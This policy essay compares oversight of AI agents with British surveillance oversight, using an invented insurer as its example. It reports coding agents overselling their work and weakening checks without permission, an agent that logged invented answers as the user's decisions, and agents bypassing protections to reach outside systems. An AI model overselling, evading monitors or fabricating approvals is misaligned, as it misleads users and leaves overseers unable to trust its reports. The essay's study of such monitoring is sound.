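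An employee's explanation may not be independent either. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which 50 specialists analysed data with an AI agent. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On the analytical choices, the specialists followed the agent 86 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. A sensible reason recorded under an employee's name in the insurer's file may therefore have come from the agent. The record should show what the agent told the employee before she decided.

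### Software that reads the transcripts

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the AI research organisation Transluce, shows what AI can find when it searches transcripts for misbehaviour. Transluce ran automated judges on 8,600 real sessions in which agents helped to write software. Some sessions came from a public dataset called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work.

The judges looked for "overselling", in which an agent gives the user a better impression of its work than the transcript supports, and "monitor evasion", in which it weakens a check on its work without the user's permission. They counted a case as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into use. Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript by detailed written instructions. When it found a severe case, an OpenAI model argued as strongly as it could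 that the behaviour was absent, and could overturn the verdict. Transluce's staff checked samples and revised the instructions.

| | Public sessions: any case | Public sessions: severe | Transluce's sessions: any case | Transluce's sessions: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The two sets differ too much for a single rate to apply to all agents. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules that an agent could break. Many sessions contained no check to evade. The insurer has a check on every refusal, so its agents would have more opportunities for evasion, though a claims agent may behave differently from one that writes code.

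In one session, a faulty tool returned 16 empty answers to questions that the agent had meant to ask the user. For each one, the agent recorded a specific decision as the user's, and it saved these decisions in a file that other agents were supposed to treat as binding. The user later asked where the answers had come from. An operator should therefore have its approval system, not the agent, record what a person approved.

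Transluce found that automated judges have more trouble identifying what an agent failed to do than what it did. To establish that an agent never started a required review, a judge has to check the entire transcript. The transcript also may not show how much a skipped test mattered.

False alarms can also be a problem. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary, reports a study in which AI auditors caught about 98 per cent of cases where agents had gamed their tasks, but it gives a figure of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. Reviewers would have to read five flagged transcripts, on average, to find two violations. That is much less work than reading every transcript, but a busy reviewer could easily start to dismiss the warnings.

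METR's investigators had to rely on such tools for the Hugging Face incident. They asked OpenAI to raise their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. According to Hall and Thompson, they still doubted at the end whether their AI's account of the other AI was true. A supervisor can reduce this doubt by having people read a random sample of the transcripts that the software did not flag, as with the tool calls that no employee checks.

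## Whether outside reviewers can be independent and well informed

People who read a sample of transcripts must be able to ask for more when something looks odd. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR could get more only if OpenAI, whose agents it was investigating, agreed. By contrast, Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) has a legal right to the records it inspects. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun working inside the company as embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with roughly the same access as an employee. The table compares the two arrangements.

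| | IPCO | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | The prime minister, on the recommendation of senior judges | Anthropic chose METR |
| Who pays? | The Home Office | METR's donors, while Anthropic supplies equipment and office space |
| What may they see? | By law, whatever they need for their work | By agreement, roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see |
| What may they publish? | An annual report, from which the prime minister may remove passages | Their findings, from which Anthropic may remove certain kinds of information |
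| What may they order? | Judges can refuse a warrant | Nothing |
| How many are they? | About 150 staff for more than 600 public authorities | Six people for one company |

### What the law gives IPCO

IPCO's independence comes mainly from the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The Commissioner and the other judicial commissioners must hold or have held high judicial office. The prime minister can dismiss one only if both houses of Parliament agree, except in a few situations, such as when a commissioner is sentenced to prison. But their terms last three years, so a commissioner who hopes for another term has some reason to avoid conflict.

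IPCO's funding is less independent because it comes from the Home Office, whose minister, the Home Secretary, signs many of the warrants the commissioners review. Although the department cannot overturn the commissioners' decisions, it can give them too little money for thorough inspections.

IPCO has about one member of staff for every four authorities, and many of its staff decide applications for communications data instead of inspecting. A small Technology Advisory Panel helps with technical questions. Inspectors therefore rely heavily on the authorities' own records and their honesty about mistakes.

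An inspector with a legal right to see everything may still not know what to ask for. In January 2023, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that MI5 had held intercepted data unlawfully because it lacked proper controls on keeping and deleting the data. The failures went back to 2014, but MI5 did not report them to IPCO until 2019. Until then, ministers and judges had approved warrants without knowing about the failures. Some MI5 staff had known for years, so an inspector who worked alongside them might have found out much sooner.

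### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning text. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and how fast its models were improving. METR designed the assessment to be repeated at regular intervals, so that its timing would not depend on model releases.

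METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR used the approved information to write a joint public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, but they had no right to approve it. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit some of its reports for approval.

Any company could leave the pilot silently until it had approved its information for the report, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left after an unwelcome finding. A police force cannot leave an IPCO inspection in this way.

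METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, as any careful inspector might. But it also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a legislator or customer would want to know which company monitored its agents worst.

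### Evaluators inside the company

Tests from outside are becoming less informative. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, warns in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. It therefore wants evaluators to have "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

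Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR's team had started. The company says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Instead, evaluators see the information and publish evidence and conclusions about the risks. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

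*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, says that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. Such sharing could reveal the kind of problem that IPCO's inspectors missed at MI5.

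Outside reviewers have found new problems even during short periods inside a company. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. Later in 2026, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI and also made new findings.

Access also lets a reviewer compare what a company publishes with what it believes. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had increased research speed significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that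 one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement was not false, but only someone who had read both versions could see how much uncertainty it left out.

OpenAI has been more restrictive. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access in September, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise because each covers only a selected question. METR, for example, will first look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run, but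 the assessment would not cover problems elsewhere.

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether models have tried this in tests or in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect it. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

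This rule prevents an assessor from publishing gossip as fact, but it makes candid conversations much less useful. Suppose an employee of the invented insurer tells a supervisor that managers expect staff to approve every refusal within a minute. No log would contain that instruction, so under Apollo's terms the supervisor would have to find other evidence, perhaps in the approval times, or ask the insurer to confirm an embarrassing practice.

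### What companies could remove from the reports

METR's agreements have given companies very different rights over what it publishes:

| Work | What METR saw | The company's rights | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, February to March 2026 | Internal models and non-public information | To redact its own non-public information, but not to approve the report | METR disclosed only the redactions it thought important |
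| Review of part of a risk report, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | To veto publication and redact any part | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| Assessment of faster AI research, 5 November | The private risk report, internal data and interviews | To redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |
| Embedded team, announced 15 October | Internal tools, with help from staff | To redact only certain categories, with no veto | METR may comment on any redactions |

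The October review shows that a company may choose not to use its strongest rights. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic made no redactions, and that they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed their work and made only minor changes in response to its comments. But they based this fairly brief review solely on Anthropic's own report, so they had little to reveal that the company had not chosen to tell them. A veto can also influence reviewers before they write anything, because they know a harsh report may never appear.

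METR had much more information for the November assessment, although Anthropic also removed much more material. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

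METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what they hid.

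Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Outside experts could have helped most with this kind of evidence. Readers know that METR's estimate is uncertain, but they cannot judge whether METR weighed the evidence sensibly.

The new terms for the embedded team are much better. Сизов reports that Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and information about how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what is missing. The November assessment began in August, before the announcement, which may explain why Anthropic still had the broader right. It is unclear how much more readers would have seen under the new terms, because some of the missing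 evidence might reveal how Anthropic builds its models.

METR has accepted redactions in other cases. When it reviewed a 2025 report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage their work, METR (2025) compared the public and private versions and found the redactions justified on balance. METR again had the unredacted version for a similar review the following March, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

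A company can also leave evidence out of its report from the start, in which case checking the redactions would not reveal it. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report in May 2026, it saw five passages that were missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It did not assess whether Anthropic had been right to leave out other non-public evidence. A supervisor of agents should therefore ask for a list of the evidence a company considered, as well as the deleted passages.

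### The objection that METR is too close to the companies

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the question in the title with a flat no. The newsletter article makes four objections:

- **Personal ties.** METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.
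- **Money.** METR accepts no cash from AI companies but takes free tokens, which have a market value. It also received $10 million through a programme of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.
- **Size.** METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.
- **Authority.** Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor.

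The first objection is serious because embedded evaluators also form new ties with the people they work beside. Bank supervisors do too, but METR's staff already belonged to the same small professional community. Rotating evaluators would therefore help less than rotating bank supervisors, since a replacement would probably come from that community as well.

The financial argument is weaker in places. Gyges suspects that the donors intended the RAND money for METR, but admits having no proof. Companies pay the accountants who audit them, so by refusing cash METR avoids a conflict that professional auditors accept. In the November assessment, METR used the free tokens mostly to analyse data. But a reviewer that needs AI to read millions of pages could not easily do without free tokens. A public fund that paid for the tokens would remove this dependence.

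METR does not seem short of money. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, more than three times IPCO's annual budget, although the commitments may cover several years. Skilled people are harder to find. To place six evaluators at each of a dozen developers, METR would need 72 people, about twice its entire staff.

METR's published work shows that it can still criticize a company it is close to. In the May review, METR (2026) said it did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how people used a model, which METR considered weak evidence because of the sample size and the way the questions were framed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with the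 company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

These disagreements are good evidence that METR is willing to contradict Anthropic's analysis. They are weaker evidence of what it would do if a finding threatened its whole relationship with Anthropic. Anthropic itself says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's independence is doubtful by that standard, since it cannot do this work without the access Anthropic grants.

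Someone other than the company could choose the evaluators. For example, a regulator might keep a list of qualified organisations and assign one to each developer for a fixed period, so that an evaluator would not lose its place for publishing an unwelcome finding. METR could be on such a list. It says it is already working with the UK's AI Security Institute and giving technical help to the EU's AI Office.

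The list would also need a test of competence. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If a second team can repeat a test, it can find mistakes in the first team's work, which is much harder when the evidence is a conversation in an office.

### Which secrets to keep from a reviewer

Governments keep surveillance methods secret because a target who knows them can avoid them. This justifies withholding them from the public but not from a judge with security clearance, so IPCO sees much that it cannot publish. The prime minister may remove passages from its annual report on grounds such as national security, after consulting the Commissioner, but must then tell Parliament that something has been removed.

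Information from foreign services is harder to share with reviewers, because those services often provide it on condition that the recipient does not pass it on. In 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court did not accept this as a reason for an agency to withhold such material from its overseers. It required the state to arrange its cooperation with foreign services so that these conditions do not obstruct oversight.

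AI companies keep information secret mainly because competitors could copy their methods and malicious actors could use some of the information to cause harm. Anthropic's explanation for the November redactions combines commercial interest with a possible safety benefit. If other developers learned how to move faster, Anthropic would lose part of its lead, and everyone would have less time to make powerful models safe. An outsider cannot tell which consideration decided a particular redaction.

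Both reasons justify putting conditions on a reviewer's access to information, but not denying it altogether. METR works with several competing companies, so an evaluator could accidentally pass one company's secret to another. Companies could reasonably insist on separate teams and a waiting period before an evaluator moves to a competitor.

Attackers may also steal material that a company shares with a reviewer. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A reviewer can reduce this risk by reading the most dangerous material on the company's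 own equipment, so that no copy leaves the company.

Confidential legal advice has a stronger claim to protection, because a company that shows it to an outsider may lose the right to withhold it from an opponent in court. But a company could abuse this protection by having its lawyers run every investigation into an incident. The reviewer should receive the underlying facts, such as the agent record, even if the lawyers' opinion of them stays private.

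The most sensitive material the insurer's agents handle is the claimants' medical files. A supervisor cannot decide whether a refusal was justified without reading the letters it was based on, so the insurer could not withhold them. The supervisor's public report would need to give only the number and type of wrong refusals.

The case for publishing evidence is stronger for AI than for surveillance. IPCO's judges apply legal tests that courts have developed over decades, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that people are talking about audits before there are standards for them, and that opaque judgements will not produce those standards. If only six people can see the evidence, other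 researchers cannot develop a better way to interpret it.

Redacted material could also be published later. Details of a training method may be valuable to competitors now but widely known within two years. A regulator could give each redaction an expiry date and let an independent person with full access decide whether to extend it. Under Anthropic's present terms, METR can say it disagrees with a redaction, but nobody can overrule the company.

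### Who can order a stop

If METR found that an Anthropic model was too dangerous to use, it could publish a warning, but it could not stop the company from using the model. IPCO has more power when approving warrants. If a judicial commissioner refuses an application, the agency may ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to reconsider it, but a minister cannot override the refusal. In urgent cases, a minister can issue a warrant before a judicial commissioner has approved it, but a commissioner must then decide within three working days whether to do so. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends, and the commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it has collected.

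After approving an ordinary warrant, IPCO works mainly through inspections and recommendations until the agency asks for a renewal. So even the surveillance model doesn't give inspectors a general power to stop activities that worry them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would give AI oversight some of the authority it lacks. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the leading companies, and it would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

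David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The concern is that leading companies will help write rules that they can afford to follow and smaller competitors cannot. This is a reasonable objection to making every developer host a team of evaluators, but it applies less to the power to block training, which would first affect the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic. A legislator could limit both measures to those companies.

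Gyges objects that self-regulation is no substitute for oversight that a company cannot refuse. The article appeared in September, and a law of the kind Amodei proposed in November would meet part of this objection, because companies could no longer opt out. But the evaluators would still not be independent if each company selected its own.

If the government has the power to order a developer to stop, a minister's approval should not be enough to use it, just as it is not enough for bulk interception. A government that buys AI for its own agencies may want a developer to continue, or may want to punish one that refuses its terms. A judge or an independent commission should therefore confirm any order to stop and be able to reject it.

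The proposed waiting period would limit how much a reviewer could find out. METR's November assessment took 11 weeks, or 77 days. A 60-day wait would have ended before METR finished, and a 90-day wait would have left about two weeks for a decision. When it finished, METR still thought the acceleration could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. If the law required near certainty before the government could act, evidence like this would probably never be enough.

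The British rule for urgent warrants lets surveillance begin before a judge reviews it, which suggests a compromise where a training run would instead stop before review. An official could stop the run immediately on the evaluators' advice, and an independent judge would have three working days to confirm or lift the order. The delay would be expensive because costly hardware might stand idle, but it would rarely destroy the work, since developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can usually continue from the latest one. By contrast, an intelligence agency that has to stop intercepting can lose a message permanently.

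The same procedure would be less disruptive at the insurer. If a supervisor saw a sudden rise in refusals, it could bar the agents from proposing refusals for three days while letting them continue to pay claims. Employees would decide the remaining cases, starting with patients waiting for treatment.

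## What people affected by agents can know, complain of and keep private

A patient waiting for the insurer's decision may not know that an agent handled her claim, let alone that a supervisor has stopped it. Before she can complain, she has to find out roughly what happened and who was responsible, and she needs a legal right against them.

### Where a company's duties come from

The European Convention on Human Rights binds only states. It covers agents that a tax office or a public hospital runs, but nobody can take an insurer to the European Court of Human Rights. The insurer's duties have to come from a contract or a statute. The Convention can still influence the statutes, because states also have a duty, known as a positive obligation, to protect people from one another.

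In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), an unknown person placed an advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy. The boy's father asked the police to find out who had done it, but the internet provider refused to identify its customer, and Finnish law gave the courts no power to compel it to. The Court held that Finland had violated the boy's right to private life. By analogy, a state might have to ensure that victims of serious harm can find out whose agent caused it.

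In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company read an employee's private messages on an account meant for work, and then dismissed him. The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. The European Court held that they had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they had not established whether the company had warned him about the monitoring or could have used a less intrusive method.

But positive obligations leave states a lot of choice in how to meet them. The Court let Romania choose how to protect employees and did not require, for example, that an independent body approve a company's monitoring in advance. The Finnish case involved a serious danger to a child, and a state may owe much less to someone whose travel claim an agent refused. A complainant must also go through the national courts first, and the boy in the Finnish case got his judgment nine years after the advertisement appeared.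 Even then, a complainant can win only against the state.

Contracts help only some of the people agents affect. The claimant can sue the insurer for money it owes her under the policy, but a clinic that receives hundreds of the agents' emails has no contract with the insurer.

Data protection law is the most useful legislation here, because it binds companies as well as public bodies and protects people whether or not they are customers. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on agents in January 2026. In the part titled *Data protection and privacy risks*, it says that agents are not legal entities and that organisations remain responsible for how they use personal information. The law firm A&O Shearman says in *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* that the ICO was the first data protection regulator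 to publish a report on the subject, and that the section on accountability fills only half a page. The ICO warns in *Next steps* that the report contains early thinking and is not guidance.

It leaves open which organisation is responsible. Data protection law puts most duties on the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and fewer on a "processor" that works on the controller's behalf. If the insurer rents its agents from a company that built them on another company's model, a claimant may struggle to tell which of the three are controllers and which are processors. The ICO lists this among the new risks that agents create.

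### How the Investigatory Powers Tribunal handles suspicions

People who suspect secret surveillance in Britain have a similar difficulty, but they can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal on suspicion alone and at no cost.

Ten human rights organisations used this route in 2013, after the Snowden disclosures, as the European Court of Human Rights recounts in *Big Brother Watch*. The government would "neither confirm nor deny" that it had intercepted their messages. The Tribunal therefore assumed, for the sake of argument, that the agencies had intercepted, stored and shared the messages, and asked whether this would have been lawful. This let the organisations challenge the rules without first proving interception, when only the government knew whether it had happened.

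After a five-day public hearing, the Tribunal held a closed one to examine GCHQ's unpublished internal rules. The organisations objected that the closed hearing was unfair. The lawyer assisting the Tribunal presented their arguments and pressed for disclosure. The government then agreed to disclose some of the rules, and a new chapter of its public code of practice later covered requests to foreign services for intercepted material.

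In 2015, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal found for two of the ten complainants. GCHQ had kept one organisation's emails for too long and had not followed its own procedure when it selected another's messages for examination. The other eight received no determination in their favour. The Tribunal's *Possible complaint outcomes* explains that "no determination" can mean either that no authority did anything to the complainant or that one did and acted lawfully, but the Tribunal does not say which in its letter.

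Complaints have rarely succeeded. In 2009, the Tribunal completed 125 cases and found for one complainant, the fourth to win since its creation in 2000. It received more than 400 new cases in 2023, over twice as many as in 2017, according to Computer Weekly's *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal explained*. The low success rate is hard to interpret because anyone may complain on suspicion, and many complainants were probably never under surveillance. The 2015 case suggests that complaints can be worth hearing even when most of the complainants lose, since everyone benefited from the published rules.

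The Tribunal's vague answer protects secret operations, and an insurer has no comparable reason to be vague. It might need to delay an answer while it investigates suspected fraud. Otherwise, it could tell claimants whether an agent read their files, wrote to them or proposed the refusal.

### When nobody knows whose agent it was

The Tribunal's complainants at least suspected particular agencies. Suppose somebody books all eight of a physiotherapist's appointments for one day under different names, then cancels them an hour before she opens. The insurer's agents might have done this while looking for the earliest appointment for a claimant, but so could a rival or a faulty agent abroad. Her booking system shows only the names, the times and the network address of a rented server, so she can't tell which of them was responsible.

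A complaints body would have to accept her case on the evidence of the damage, without requiring her to show that an agent was involved. It would then need the power to order the company that rents out the server to name its customer, which the Finnish courts lacked. If the customer was the insurer, the body could search the agent records for bookings at her practice. If the customer was in another country, the body might be unable to investigate further. She should not have to guess which regulator to contact, so the first one she approached would have to pass her complaint to the right one.

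This works only if the record identifies the agent. In October 2026, the ICO asked companies for evidence on logs that record an agent's identity alongside its actions, and on audit trails showing what it did and with whose data, as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*. An agent could also show an identifier to every website it visits. If that identifier were permanent and public, websites could recognise someone's personal agent at a pharmacy one day and at a divorce lawyer's the next. An identifier that changes often, and that only the complaints body can link to an operator, would reveal less.

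The Tribunal's use of assumed facts could also help. If the insurer's records for that hour were missing, the complaints body could assume that the insurer's agents had made the bookings and ask whether their permissions would have allowed it. If so, the body could order the insurer to limit the number of bookings per clinic. It should not award the physiotherapist compensation on an assumption alone, but a legislator could require an operator that failed to keep a required record to prove that its agents did not cause the harm. Otherwise, an operator might benefit from losing the record.

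### Incident reports that victims never see

American states have begun to require companies to report serious AI incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the authorities. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, as The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

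These reports go to officials, and neither law requires the developer to tell the people it harmed. A shorter deadline helps the authorities contain the damage, but it doesn't help victims who never hear of the report. The laws also target catastrophic risks from frontier models, so eight lost appointments, or even a thousand wrongly refused claims, would fall far below the threshold.

Legislators could also require operators to notify victims they can identify. European data protection law already requires organisations to tell people directly if a leak of their personal data is likely to put them at high risk. If the insurer discovered that an update had made its agents misread a type of doctor's letter, it would have to write to every claimant it had refused because of such a letter. This would be much easier than notifying people who had been under surveillance, since the insurer has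 the claimants' addresses.

### Complaints under data protection law

In Britain, anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and the organisation must normally answer within a month. They can also complain to the ICO or sue for compensation. The patient whom an agent persuaded to withdraw her claim could request the email and perhaps the agent's notes on her case. The ICO suggests in *Innovation opportunities* that agents could help organisations find the relevant data, as long as somebody makes sure they do not send people invented information.

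The law also has rules for important decisions that a machine makes with little human involvement. The organisation must inform the people affected, who can contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The insurer could argue that these rules do not apply to its refusals, because an employee checks each one. This check is a safeguard taken from the surveillance model, but it could deprive claimants of these rights unless regulators examine whether the employee really reviews the refusals. The patient who withdrew her claim has a different problem, because the insurer never made a decision that she could contest.

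All these rights depend on knowing whom to ask. The ICO calls it "invisible processing" when people don't know that an organisation is using their information and so can't exercise their rights. It expects this problem to get worse as agents exchange information with one another without people seeing it. An organisation that obtains someone's data from another source must normally tell that person within a reasonable period. If an insurer's agent collects a detail from a clinic, uses it within a second and passes it on, the insurer needs to have told the person beforehand that this could happen.

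Data protection law helps the physiotherapist much less, because her loss comes from empty appointments and the agent may have used no personal information about her. The ICO can act only where personal information is involved, so it would need a wider mandate to serve as a general complaints body for agents.

On 8 October 2026, the ICO announced that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and uses of agents. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that in some of the reported cases, agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems such as Hugging Face's. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Neely, a consultant, stresses in *AI agents* (2026) that the enquiries are continuing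 and nobody has been found in breach.

The regulator's earlier work on AI models produced more results. After two years of scrutiny, ten large developers had changed how they handle personal data or promised to do so, for example by giving people clearer information and stronger ways to use their rights. An eleventh, xAI, is under formal investigation over its Grok chatbot. The regulator achieved these results by supervising whole companies, without anyone having to prove that a particular developer had used their data.

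On the same day, the ICO also opened a call for evidence, which closed on 20 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document that sets out how the ICO interprets existing law. The document is not binding, but responses to the call will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The ICO will take that code into account when it enforces the law.

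Rijo counts 30 requests for evidence, eight of them about transparency. Those eight cover, among other things, the summaries an agent produces when it finishes a task. Such a summary would help the insurer's claims manager, but the claimant would see it only if the code gave her a right to it. The ICO also asks whether uncertainty about data protection has delayed or stopped companies from using agents, so the answers may include arguments for lighter duties. Companies that build or use agents have more time and reason to reply than people who do not know that an agent affected them.

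### The record as a bulk store of private data

To answer any of these complaints, the insurer needs detailed records, which will contain private information about claimants and other people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls for an auditable chain from the source data through the agent's inferences and decisions to the action and its effects, with an entry for each handover between agents. For one travel claim, this could include a medical letter and an email from the claimant's sister, who never dealt with the insurer. It could also include the agent's guess that the claimant is pregnant, which she never told the insurer.

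An insurer that keeps such records for every claim has built something similar to an intelligence agency's store of intercepted messages. The risk is greater with a personal assistant, whose records could cover several years of one person's mail, calendar, searches and purchases. The ICO warns that such assistants concentrate personal information.

An agent's log can reveal private facts even if it leaves out the text of letters and emails. Suppose it shows only that the agent opened a claim at 09:02, wrote to a cancer clinic at 09:04 and wrote to a hospice at 09:20. Anyone who reads this can guess what is wrong with the claimant. The European Court of Human Rights requires the same safeguards for metadata as for content, and there is good reason to apply that rule to agents' logs.

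Searches of the store also need limits. A supervisor's search for refusals above €1,000 singles out nobody, but a search for one claimant's name targets her, as a strong selector does in surveillance. The supervisor should therefore record a reason for searching by name and get a colleague's approval first, unless the claimant has asked for the search herself. These rules would keep a curious employee of the insurer from looking through a neighbour's file unnoticed.

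The Court's rules on transfers matter because many organisations might want a copy of the transcripts, including the auditor, the model's developer and the supplier of the AI that reads them. The insurer could remove names from any extracts it sends out. A developer investigating a fault may need only the agent's instructions and tool calls, with invented medical details replacing the real ones.

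The police and intelligence agencies might also ask for agent records. The Russian law in *Podchasov* combined compulsory storage of everyone's messages with access for the security service. A law that makes companies keep complete agent records would also create compulsory storage, even if its only purpose was to protect the people in the records. Such a law should therefore forbid general access for other purposes and require a judge's approval for individual requests.

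### How long to keep the record

Storage periods involve the most direct conflict between review and privacy. Suppose the insurer handles 20,000 claims with medical letters every month, and refuses 1,000 of them or receives a withdrawal. Each month, five people discover more than six months later that an agent treated them wrongly. If the insurer deletes everything after six months, none of the five can use the record to prove it. If it keeps everything for three years, nearly all of them can, but a thief who copied the store would get the letters from six times as many claims:

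| Storage rule | Claims in the store | Can the late complainants use the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything for six months | 120,000 | No |
| Everything for three years | 720,000 | Nearly all |
| Refused and withdrawn claims for three years, the rest for six months | 150,000 | Nearly all |

Under the second rule, the insurer would hold the letters from 600,000 additional claims to help about 60 people a year. The third rule would help almost the same people while holding letters from only 30,000 additional claims. Like the British agencies' storage limits, it treats different kinds of data differently.

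The third rule works only if the insurer knows which claims might lead to a complaint. A claimant who received €200 instead of the €2,000 she was owed would count as paid, and the insurer would delete the evidence after six months. The insurer could also keep records of partly paid claims for longer, but each such addition brings it closer to keeping everything. The ICO says organisations should not give agents access to information just because it might be useful in future. By the same reasoning, they should not keep records just because an overseer might want them one day. The ICO still considers it an open research question how much personal information an organisation needs to store to govern its agents.

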